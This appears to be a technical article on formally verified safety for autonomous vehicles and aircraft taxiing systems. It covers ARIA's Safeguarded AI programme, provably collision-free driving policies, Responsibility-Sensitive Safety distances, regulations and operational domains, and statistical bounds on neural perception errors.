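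### Where Safeguarded AI stands

The British research agency ARIA has been trying to put guaranteed safe AI into practice since mid-2024, through a programme with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical applications under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

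The programme has since changed direction. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved £18 million from it to tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second call for applications in cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical processes. Projects from the first phase will run to their scheduled end.

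ARIA now puts cybersecurity first. It is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack the software. Ammann points to HACMS, an American military programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. Those proofs covered software, but not what a helicopter's sensors might misread.

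Work on richer models continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams developing languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Several of these projects are still active and others have closed. Ammann still plans to move on to physical systems as the tools mature, but the programme ends in late 2027. The change is not evidence that modelling the physical world has failed, since ARIA gives other reasons for it. But the programme is now less likely to show before it ends whether guaranteed safe AI works outside software.

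### Objections to dividing the system

Guan and colleagues make a common objection, that modular systems lose information between modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of an object detector that outputs only a box and a label and leaves out the rest of the scene. The box around a child is the same whether the child is watching the car or chasing a ball.

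Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want engineers to verify that each translation preserves positions, timing, uncertainty and whatever else matters for safety. Designers can also give the planner more information than they give the safety check. A learned planner can use everything the cameras record, while the braking rule needs only distance and speed. This answers much of the objection as it applies to driving well, but the safety check still cannot react to the ball if nobody has included balls in the semantic model.

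Errors can also compound. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a wrong plan and possibly a collision. If each of five modules is right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, the chain is right only about 95% of the time.

Contracts can handle accumulated errors if they are numerical, because the allowances can be added together. If the network may be wrong by 2 metres, a delay adds another 2 and the map may be off by half a metre, the controller subtracts 4.5 metres. The drawback is that the car always keeps its distance as if all three errors were at their maximum. Mistaking a red light for green is harder to handle, because no margin makes up for it. The car needs other evidence, such as moving cross traffic, and a rule to treat an uncertain light as red. Mistakes can also build up inside a single end-to-end network, and Kapse notes that their source is then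 hard to trace.

The most serious objection is that no adequate world model exists for open settings. Harel and Marron found that even the best verification methods worked only for single components or for greatly simplified models of a whole system. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't supply the missing descriptions of the street. Zheng and colleagues concede that the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete in the open world, and that better perception alone cannot remove the resulting uncertainty. Sifakis points out that even a perfect predictor would not be enough, because a prediction doesn't determine what the car should do.

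One reply is to limit where the system operates. Sifakis and Harel consider driving within a fixed area much easier, because fewer situations can arise and the operator can install extra equipment along the road. Another is to include uncertainty in the model. Ammann wants models that can combine known probabilities with uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. A car's model could then use a measured failure rate for the brakes and allow a pedestrian to move in any physically possible way. Ammann also suggests checking during operation whether new observations still fit the model. These replies reduce the problem, but the objection still holds for open roads, because none of them covers an object that nobody thought of and that the car doesn't recognise as unusual.

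### The choices a designer faces

The designer first has to decide which parts of the system to learn and which to model. A part should probably be learned if engineers add another exception to its rules after every incident. Modelling is probably the better choice if retraining keeps fixing one case and breaking another, and anyone could have written down the right answer.

Designers next choose what information crosses the boundary between the learned and modelled parts. An interface is too narrow if the cameras can record a danger without the planner receiving it. It is too wide if nobody can write a contract for it, for example when one network passes another a thousand unlabelled numbers.

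The error allowance e can be too small or too large. If readings from the road have errors larger than e, the proof no longer applies, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Frequent braking on an empty road suggests that e is too large, or that the network detects obstacles that aren't there.

A designer who lets the network output "unknown" also has to set a threshold for that output and decide how the car responds to it. If the car keeps stopping, the threshold is too strict for the places where it drives. A more worrying sign is "unknown" disappearing from the records soon after someone complained about the stops, because somebody may have loosened the threshold without improving the network.

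Finally, the designer has to choose which properties are worth proving. If most serious incidents involve situations the proofs don't cover, such as overtaking, junctions or obstacles the network never reported, the team has proved what was easy to prove and should work on those situations instead.

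## Writing down the environment and its assumptions

The braking car's model contains one distance and one speed. A model for crossing a junction needs more information, such as which roads meet there, who has priority and how far the car can see. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, put this information into a semantic model, design an autopilot that uses it, and prove that cars with this autopilot never collide. They assume that a separate perception module always supplies the correct positions and speeds of the vehicles in view.

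### A map made of lengths

The map is a graph, a set of points joined by edges. Each edge is a stretch of road with a direction and a length, so a position is an edge and a distance along it. The autopilot measures all distances along the route. Two cars on either side of a hairpin bend may be 10 metres apart in a straight line but 200 metres apart by road, and only the distance by road matters for braking.

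Edges that cross each other or end at the same point form a junction, and the rest of the map is plain road. Signs and traffic lights also have positions on the map. Those that control a junction have a critical distance, the length of route beyond the sign or light where two cars could collide.

A car sees only part of this map, called its visibility zone. The zone depends on how far the car can see along its own route and up each road that joins or crosses that route. Bends, bad weather and parked lorries shorten these distances.

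The model assumes the worst about everything beyond the car's view. It places a fictitious vehicle where the view ahead ends, and the car must always be able to stop before reaching it. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² may drive at 20 m/s when it can see 40 metres ahead, but only 14 m/s when it can see 20 metres. If a side road looks empty, the model places another fictitious vehicle where the view up that road ends, approaching at the speed limit. Fog and blind corners shorten the view, so the same rules cover them.

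### Three situations and one free space

Bozga and Sifakis sort everything the autopilot can encounter into three types of configuration. In a road configuration, no junction is in view and the car only has to deal with what is ahead in its lane. In a merging configuration, the car's route joins a road or lane where other vehicles have priority. In a crossing configuration, the car's route passes through a junction that other vehicles also use. Overtaking counts as two merges, one into the next lane and one back.

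In each configuration, the car is responsible for its free space, the stretch of its route that it may currently use. The free space ends at the nearest obstacle the car has to respect, which may be a vehicle or a sign, and is never longer than the car's stopping distance at the speed limit. If the limit is 20 m/s and the road is empty, the free space is 40 metres long. If a vehicle is 25 metres ahead, the free space shrinks to 25 metres and the car may drive at no more than 15.8 m/s, because it must always be able to stop within its free space.

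Lower speed limits ahead work the same way. If a limit of 10 m/s begins in 15 metres, the free space ends 10 metres beyond the sign, since a car at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop. This again gives 25 metres of free space and a maximum speed of 15.8 m/s, from which the car can just slow to 10 m/s by the sign.

### Crossing a main road

Suppose the car needs to cross a main road with a speed limit of 20 m/s. The crossing has a yield sign, and the critical section beyond the sign is 16 metres long.

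In the caution phase, the car treats the yield sign as an obstacle and approaches it at a speed from which it can still stop there. In every cycle, it also calculates the time t it would need to leave the critical section. To do this, it simulates its own drive step by step, treating the nearest vehicle beyond the crossing as if it were standing still. The car may go if

V·t + V²/(2B) ≤ d,

where V is the speed limit on the main road, B is the braking of the arriving car and d is that car's distance from the crossing.

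Starting from a standstill and accelerating at 2 m/s², the car takes 4 seconds to cover the 16 metres. In that time, an approaching car at the speed limit covers 80 metres, and it needs another 40 to stop. The nearest approaching car must therefore be at least 120 metres away. If the main road is clear early enough, the car can cross without stopping. If a queue on the far side reaches back into the critical section, the simulated drive never leaves that section, so the car waits at the sign.

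Once the condition holds, the progress phase begins. The car no longer treats the sign as an obstacle and instead follows the vehicle beyond the crossing, driving as fast as it can while being able to stop behind that vehicle. It doesn't reconsider halfway, because stopping in the middle of the main road would be worse than continuing.

The 40 metres for stopping are included, even though the car has left the crossing by then, because the arriving car's free space can extend 40 metres ahead of it. Without this margin, both cars could be entitled to the same piece of road at the same time.

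### Why safe parts make a safe whole

The main theorem is that traffic that starts in a safe state stays safe, with no collisions and no violations of the model's traffic rules. The theorem holds for any number of cars, so it is another exception to Sifakis and Harel's claim about global properties, although it covers simplified traffic.

The proof is by induction, like the one for the braking car. Its invariant is that every car can stop within its free space and that any car in the progress phase still meets the condition that allowed it to proceed. The invariant implies that no two free spaces overlap. Every car stays within its own free space during a cycle, so no two cars touch.

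The remaining step is to show that the invariant still holds after the cycle. It could fail if something new appeared in front of a car, closer than the obstacle the car was following. On the main road, this could only be a car from the side road. But the side-road car got permission to go only because the main-road car's free space would not reach the crossing before the side-road car had left it. The proof for each car therefore relies on the other cars following their policies.

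A car must also meet the conditions of a new policy at the moment it switches to it. Bozga and Sifakis ensure this with four assumptions, which they call mild:

- A stretch of plain road separates any two junctions or merging points, so a car deals with one at a time.
- The point where a car's view ends never moves back towards the car, and a car at the entrance of a junction can see all of it.
- Speed limits are well separated and never rise on the way to a junction.
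- A cycle is so short that a car driving at the speed limit covers no more than its stopping distance. With a lowest limit of 5 km/h and braking at 3.4 m/s², a cycle may last 200 milliseconds.

Engineers can check most of these assumptions on the map before any car drives. The visibility assumption is stronger because it depends on the weather. Suppose a sudden shower cuts the view of a car at 20 m/s from 40 metres to 20. The fictitious vehicle is now only 20 metres away, too close for the car to stop before reaching it, so the policy has no permitted command. Full braking is the obvious response and would stop the car within the stretch that was clear a moment earlier, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

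### What the theorem takes for granted

An earlier version, *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2022), used a central program to allocate a free space to every vehicle. The newer version has no coordinator, because the traffic rules determine who may use which piece of road. This is closer to real traffic, but the proof now depends on all drivers obeying those rules.

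The crossing example shows how much speeding by other drivers the autonomous car can tolerate. An arriving car that is 120 metres away and travelling at 30 m/s instead of 20 reaches the crossing after 4 seconds, just as the autonomous car leaves it. A faster one could hit it. Changing lanes depends on a more fragile assumption, that every driver who is about to change lanes signals first.

The model's only obstacles are vehicles and signals, so it also leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and lost cargo. It controls speed and leaves steering to another part of the car. It does not yet cover U-turns or parking, and the 2024 paper lists testing in simulation as future work. I would therefore treat the theorem as a proof that the method of construction works, not as evidence about the safety of any existing car.

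### How far to stay behind another car

Bozga and Sifakis require a car to be able to stop before the current position of the vehicle in front, as if that vehicle could halt on the spot. This is safe but wasteful, because a moving vehicle also needs some distance to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, takes that distance into account. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction as

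d_min = max(0, vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/(2B) − w²/(2F)).

Here v is the rear car's speed and w is the front car's speed. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to A during that time, and then brakes at B or harder. The front car brakes at no more than F. The first three terms are the braking car's formula with ρ in place of T.

Suppose that both cars are driving at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, A is 2 m/s² and F is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it starts braking, at which point its speed is 21 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops within 25 metres, so the gap must be 40.4 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, it needs 36.75 metres and the gap shrinks to 22 metres.

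When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking within ρ seconds and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Its driving is otherwise unrestricted. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), the advantage of this rule is that it reduces a question about the future to a condition the car can check now.

The proof only has to cover two moments, because the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has come to a halt. This is true only if B is smaller than F, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can manage only 4 m/s², both travelling at 20 m/s. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the car gets 1.9 metres closer to the lorry before its better brakes take effect, so it would hit the lorry if it started one metre behind. Assuming that any vehicle in front might brake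 very hard avoids the problem.

The safe distance between cars driving towards each other is the sum of both stopping distances, including what each car covers while responding. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. If it brakes at 6 m/s² and the other car at 4, with the remaining values as before, they need 112 metres between them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS for both directions, but treats them separately and assumes that a car stops before it changes direction. Like Bozga and Sifakis's rules about junctions, this ensures that the car is in a safe state when it moves from one model to the other.

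With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident. They don't aim to prevent every accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars around it all close in. They base their rules on the legal duty to take reasonable care. For example, drivers must not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly, and must be careful where they cannot see far. Hasuo notes that the proofs also exclude events such as a comet bringing the front car to a sudden halt. Bozga and Sifakis's car would avoid a collision even in that case, but it has to keep a longer gap.

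### Who should choose the numbers

Changing a single number reduced the gap from 40.4 to 22 metres, so it matters who chooses that number. If every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps the minimum gap at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,600 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,700 with the shorter one. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and has to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the gap grows to 65.4 metres and the lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour.

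Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values, since these determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. Letting manufacturers set them would also create a conflict of interest. Under RSS, as Hasuo explains, a vehicle that respects the principles is not responsible for an accident, so a manufacturer that chose its own assumptions about other drivers would also be choosing when those drivers are to blame.

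But a regulator doesn't know how well a particular car brakes. It makes sense for manufacturers to measure and prove the figures for their own cars, such as B and ρ, and for public authorities to set the limits on what manufacturers may assume about other road users.

European law partly does this. The original version of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which has since changed, lets a driverless car that turns or crosses assume that drivers with priority react within 1.5 seconds and brake at no more than 3 m/s². With these figures, a car arriving at 20 m/s would need 97 metres to stop instead of 40, and the car at the yield sign would have to wait for a gap of 177 metres instead of 120. Manufacturers may use other values if they document them and support them with data from cars in service.

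For following distance, the same regulation requires a driverless car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. Assuming that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² is therefore not enough if it can brake at 10 m/s².

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets the minimum gap to the vehicle in front with a table instead of a formula. In the 2021 text published by Lexploria, the minimum at 60 km/h is 26.7 metres. With the values used above for response time, acceleration and the front car's braking, RSS gives the same gap at that speed if the rear car brakes at about 4.4 m/s². A table is easier to enforce, but this one does not account for wet roads or the speed of the vehicle in front.

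IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider. According to IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, a companion document gives guidance on finding suitable values. The standard excludes perception errors, which need their own error bounds, and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

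Recorded traffic is an obvious source of values. Certad Hernandez, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the IEEE method and extracted limits on the movements of other road users from a set of recordings. However, road users may brake harder than they did in the recordings. The European Commission therefore warns manufacturers not to limit the values for critical situations to those already in databases.

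### Turning "where it works" into conditions

All these assumptions hold only in some places and some weather. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, complains that earlier definitions were ambiguous and proposes a formal one. A phrase such as "urban roads in good weather" is no use to a computer, which needs conditions that it can evaluate as true or false. For the braking car, they might be

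```
position inside the mapped area
∧  speed limit ≤ 20 m/s
∧  view ahead ≥ 43 m
∧  no rain or snow
∧  road temperature ≥ 4 °C
```

Each condition should support something in the proof. The car needs 43 metres of view because, when travelling at 20 m/s, it may accelerate only if it has 42.8 metres left. The last two conditions support the assumption that the brakes achieve 5 m/s², which requires a coefficient of friction of about 0.5 between the tyres and the road. A car cannot measure friction well until it brakes, so engineers use rain and temperature as imperfect substitutes. For example, a dry, warm road with spilt oil meets every condition on the list, but the car won't stop in time.

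ISO 34503 is an international standard for classifying such conditions (ISO, 2023). ASAM (2025), an association that develops vehicle-testing standards, released OpenODD, a machine-readable format with rules that include or exclude particular conditions. It also represents the car's current conditions, so a program can compare them with those the designers intended.

The European regulation lets the manufacturer set the limits of the domain but requires the car to recognise them. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, road markings and the type of road. When the car reaches the limit of its domain, it must stop safely, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Braking at that rate from 20 m/s takes 5 seconds and 50 metres, so the car has to anticipate the limit, which is easy at the edge of a map but much harder with rain.

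In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Three months earlier, the law firm Sidley wrote in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) that the draft would require manufacturers to describe the geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users in their domain, while its general requirements for driving behaviour were qualitative. Much will therefore depend on how authorities interpret those requirements. The guidance for this is still a draft and may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

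Narrowing the domain is often the easiest way to make an assumption true. If the autopilot needs a view of 120 metres up a main road, the operator can exclude every crossing with a shorter view.

### How a model of the surroundings goes wrong

The most dangerous mistake is to leave someone or something out of the environment model. Bozga and Sifakis's model has no pedestrians, so a child between two parked vans doesn't shorten the car's calculated free space. The proof doesn't reveal the omission, which shows up on the road as a collision or an emergency stop even though every written assumption held. Engineers can look for omissions earlier by comparing the model with a list made by somebody else, such as the one in the European regulation, which includes animals, debris and shopping carts.

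Adding the missing person doesn't settle what the car must do about them. The same regulation requires a car driving at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The regulator accepted a weaker guarantee in that case instead of assuming that no one will step out.

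Other models include the right actors but restrict their behaviour too tightly. If the front car in the RSS example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops 5 metres earlier, and a car following at 40.4 metres can hit it at 6.3 m/s. This kind of error shows up in recordings well before it causes a crash, because any vehicle that brakes harder than 8 m/s² violates the assumption, even with nobody behind it. Engineers can count these violations and check whether they are rare enough.

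Raising every limit until nobody exceeds it leads to the opposite problem. In the crossing example, suppose a wall blocks the view up the main road beyond 100 metres. The model then always places a fictitious vehicle 100 metres away, but the car needs a gap of 120 metres, so it waits at the yield sign forever. When this happens, the car stands still with no real vehicle in view, and its log shows the same condition failing every cycle. If the speed limit on the main road were 15 m/s, the car would need only 82.5 metres and could go.

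Pedestrians cause the same difficulty. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) asks whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment. A car designed on that assumption would have to slow to 4.5 m/s when 2 metres from anyone on the kerb and stop as it drew level. Bozga and Sifakis give less extreme examples of excessive caution, such as stopping at a yield sign when the main road is clear or staying behind a slow lorry when the next lane is free.

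Rules that are reasonable separately can conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a rule that a car should speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. If the car in front is also braking, the car in the middle would have to accelerate and brake at once. They avoid this by letting every rule set only an upper limit on acceleration. The car can then deal with each neighbour separately and obey the lowest limit, which satisfies all the others.

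A yellow light can be too short for an approaching car, depending on the car's speed and braking. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the yellow light lasts 3 seconds, the car covers 60 metres before the light turns red. A car that is 63 metres away when the light turns yellow can neither stop in time nor get through at the speed limit. Bozga and Sifakis's policy prevents this by requiring the car to remain able to stop until it is close enough to reach the junction during the yellow phase. In this example, the car slows to about 19 m/s on the approach, even though the light is green.

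Under the paper's rule for all-way stops, the car that stopped first goes first, so two cars that stop at exactly the same time both wait. The proof excludes this conflict, and the paper suggests resolving it with a fixed order of priority between the entrances. On the road, such conflicts make a car freeze or keep switching between two actions. Engineers can search for them in advance by having a solver look for a state in which every possible action breaks at least one rule.

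## Connecting learned perception to the model

Bozga and Sifakis's proof assumes that the autopilot always has the correct positions and speeds of the vehicles in view. In a real car, these values usually come from neural networks that process camera images, and they are sometimes wrong. To use such a proof on the road, engineers have to state a limit on the network's error and then check whether the network stays within it.

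### Why the specification cannot be about pixels

Nobody can formally state the obvious specification, that the network sees correctly. For the braking car, this would mean that the network outputs the true distance for every picture, but nobody can define that distance, or an obstacle, in terms of pixels. Anyone who could would be able to run the definition as a program and would not need the network.

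Checking every picture is also impossible. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) put the number of possible 1,000-by-600-pixel colour pictures at 256 to the power of 1.8 million. Almost all of these are noise that no camera will ever record, but nobody can define the realistic ones precisely enough to check only those.

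One approach is to prove that a network gives the same label to a whole group of similar inputs. A program sorts the training examples into clusters whose members share a label, and a solver then checks that the network gives this label to every input within a certain distance of a cluster's centre. For a network that advises drones on avoiding collisions, the solver proved 125 such regions completely safe. But that network takes only five numbers as input, while a picture has 1.8 million, and a new picture from the road is likely to lie outside every region.

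The network's output is easier to specify. As Zheng and colleagues point out, safety requirements such as avoiding collisions concern objects and their positions, not pixels. A contract can therefore compare the network's distance estimate with the true distance, regardless of how the network computed it. Engineers can test this contract by driving with a more accurate instrument alongside the camera.

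### What wrong measurements cost the braking car

As before, suppose that the reported distance d̂ is never more than 2 metres above the true one, but that the measured speed v̂ may now also be up to 0.5 m/s below the true one. The controller has to assume the worst in both cases, so it may accelerate only if

d̂ − 2 ≥ (v̂ + 0.5)T + AT²/2 + (v̂ + 0.5 + AT)²/(2B).

At a measured speed of 20 m/s, with the other values as before, the terms on the right are 2.05, 0.01 and 42.85 metres. The measured distance must therefore be at least 46.9 metres, compared with 42.8 metres if the measurements were perfect.

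Each error adds about 2 metres at this speed. At 30 m/s the distance error still adds 2 metres, but the speed error adds 3.1 metres because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

### The weakest assumption that keeps the system safe

This contract is enough to keep the car safe, but it is stricter than necessary. Suppose the speed measurement is perfect and the controller uses the original rule, so at 20 m/s the car accelerates if the distance reading is at least 42.8 metres. If the obstacle is really 100 metres away, the car can safely accelerate whether the network reports 50 metres or 500. If the network reports 10 metres, the car brakes, which is also safe. An error is dangerous only if the true distance is below 42.8 metres and the network reports 42.8 metres or more.

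The car is safe if the network's distance reading is below the limit for the current speed whenever the true distance is. This is the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, because any network that violates it can cause a crash.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) compute such assumptions automatically in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They leave out the camera and the network, which nobody can model well, and describe the controller and the vehicle's motion with a finite number of states.

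The first step is to check that the system is safe if every estimate is correct, since no network could make up for a faulty controller. The second is to assume the network can output anything and find every state in which the vehicle violates its specification. A program then works backwards from these states. If a state leads to a violation whatever the network outputs next, the program rules out the estimate that led to that state. The result is a small state machine that accepts exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the vehicle safe. The network's size doesn't affect the calculation, because the calculation doesn't involve the network.

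Proving that a real network satisfies the assumption is still infeasible, but engineers can test the network against the assumption or monitor at runtime whether it holds.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

The paper applies this method to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The network uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

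In the coarsest model, the aircraft is left of the centre line, near it or right of it, and points left, straight ahead or right, so the network has nine possible outputs. The controller and the aircraft together have 99 states, while the assumption has only 7. In the finest model, the network has 303 possible outputs, the controller and the aircraft together have 92,709 states, and the assumption has 301. The calculation for this model took 81.5 seconds on a laptop.

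The program also turns the assumption into requirements for individual pictures. If the aircraft is near the right edge and pointing right, the controller must turn it left, and three of the network's nine possible outputs make it do so. The network can therefore safely report that the aircraft is near the centre line, provided it also reports that the aircraft is pointing right. If the aircraft is near the centre line and pointing straight ahead, all nine outputs are safe for the moment. Engineers can see from these requirements which mistakes matter, which they can't see from the network's overall accuracy. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, their industrial partner is using them to work out what to require of the network.

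The version for runtime monitoring cannot use the aircraft's true position, because the aircraft cannot measure it directly. It uses only the network's estimates, and works out from each one how the controller will respond. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line and an estimate makes it turn right. It must now be to the right and pointing right, so the next estimate has to make it turn left. If the estimate does not, the system aborts. This works because the modelled aircraft starts from a known position and always responds to a command in the same way, but wind or a slippery surface could put a real aircraft somewhere else.

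The monitor keeps the modelled aircraft safe, but does so by stopping it often. The paper finds that the probability of violating the assumption approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps going, although more slowly with a more accurate network. The error rates in its appendix imply a probability of about 8% after two steps.

### Replacing the network with its error rates

The weakest assumption allows for a network that makes the worst possible mistakes, but real networks make some mistakes much more often than others. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, use this in a companion study of TaxiNet. They ran the network on 11,108 pictures and counted its answers in a confusion matrix, a table that compares true values with reported ones. For the heading, they counted:

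| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Each row gives a set of probabilities. When the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, the network reports this correctly in 4,748 of 7,035 pictures, or 67.5%, and reports left in 30.4%. The study then replaces the camera and the network with a random component that gives wrong answers at these rates. Together with the controller and the aircraft's motion, this forms a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The model checker PRISM can calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second.

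The result is a probability for the whole system, which the network's accuracy alone cannot provide. The table contains a zero because the network never reported "right" when the aircraft was pointing left, so the model treats this mistake as impossible. But by the same calculation as for failure-free driving, zero mistakes in 2,101 pictures only show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.14%. At ten pictures a second, this would still allow one such mistake about every 70 seconds.

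Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, which account for the limited number of pictures. But they left out mistakes that never occurred in the data, and they could not calculate intervals for more than four steps within a two-hour limit.

### Turning past errors into a bound

A proof like the one for the braking car needs a limit on the error, such as 2 metres, instead of a table of mistakes. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that calculates such a limit from errors on data the network did not train on, and gives how often the limit will hold.

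Suppose engineers record 999 stops and note the network's largest overestimate of the distance in each. They sort these 999 numbers from smallest to largest and take the 990th as the limit e. In the next stop, the largest overestimate will be no more than e with a probability of at least 99%. The reason is simple. If the new stop is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in 990 of them it doesn't exceed e. With N recorded errors and an allowed failure probability α, the limit is the error with the rank

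⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The method requires only that the old and new errors be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The engineers don't need to know how the network works or how its errors vary. The 99% is an average over all the sets of stops they might have recorded, so with a particular set, the limit might hold in 98.5% or 99.5% of future stops.

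Whole stops are a better basis for the limit than individual frames, even though there are far more frames. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a limit that holds in 99% of frames fails about 360 times an hour. A stop from 20 m/s takes 40 frames. If the errors were independent, the limit would hold throughout the stop only 67% of the time, since 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67.

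Engineers can correct for this with the union bound, under which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. To reach 99% for the whole stop, the limit for each frame must hold with 99.975% probability. This usually requires a much larger e, so the car keeps a longer distance. Frames from one drive also violate exchangeability, because each frame looks much like the one before it. Treating a whole stop as a single example avoids both problems.

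Limiting very rare failures still requires a great deal of driving. The rank in the formula cannot exceed N, so N must be at least 1/α − 1. For 99%, this is only 99 stops. But to limit failures to one in 10⁸ one-hour drives, engineers would have to record almost 10⁸ hours, a third of the error-free driving that the same target required without conformal prediction.

### Limits that depend on the situation

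A single limit on the network's error has to cover the largest error it can make. If the network can overestimate the distance to an obstacle by 4 metres at long range but only by half a metre close up, the controller has to subtract 4 metres from every reading, even close to the obstacle. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates a separate limit for each region of the system's states.

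In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) extend the method to regions in several dimensions. For each recorded run, they find the largest error within each region and apply conformal prediction to these maxima. Each region gets its own allowed failure probability, and these must add up to the total for the whole run, here 5%. By the union bound, all the limits hold simultaneously for an entire run with probability at least 95%.

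A search program chooses the boundaries and divides the 5%. It gives extra weight to regions the system visits often and to the early steps of a run, because early errors have more time to grow. The boundaries and the limits have to come from different runs, because limits calculated from the same runs used to choose the boundaries would look better than they are.

Given the limits, a program calculates every state the system could reach at each step. If none of these states is dangerous, the system is safe with at least 95% probability. The calculation leaves out the camera but still uses everything engineers know about the system's motion.

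One experiment used Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to climb a hill by first rolling back to gain speed. A network estimated the car's position from blurred pictures. Geng and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps each and kept half for testing. Setting limits by position, in seven regions, reduced the total width of the reachable sets to 4.36, from 5.51 with the best earlier method, which sets limits by time. The limits held throughout 95.2% of the test runs. But the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, because whenever the set of possible states crosses a boundary between regions, the program has to follow each part separately.

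There was almost no improvement in the second experiment, which simulated a one-tenth-scale racing car using laser measurements to drive around a corner. The total area of the reachable sets fell from 2.469 to 2.456 m², and the guaranteed distance from the wall rose by about a centimetre. Dividing the states into regions is therefore worthwhile mainly if the network's errors depend strongly on position and little on time.

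### When conditions change

These probabilities apply only to conditions like those in the data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides TaxiNet's pictures into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright pictures but only 54% of the dark ones.

They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps, assuming at least a 90% probability that it starts on the line and pointing straight ahead. The worst-case probability was 3% in bright light, 55% in the dark and 31% with all pictures combined. The combined figure overstates the risk in bright light and understates it in the dark. With fewer dark pictures in the data, it could have looked acceptable even though taxiing in the dark was just as dangerous.

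Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate confusion matrix for each condition. They also give a rule for journeys on which nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. It uses an invariant, like the proof for the braking car, but this one limits the probabilities of the aircraft's possible positions. If every stretch preserves the invariant and has an error probability of at most ε, the probability of an error in k stretches is at most

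1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε = 1%, the probability of error over ten stretches is at most 9.6%, regardless of the order of light and dark. The rule covers only conditions for which engineers have data, so it gives no figure for fog if they never recorded data in fog.

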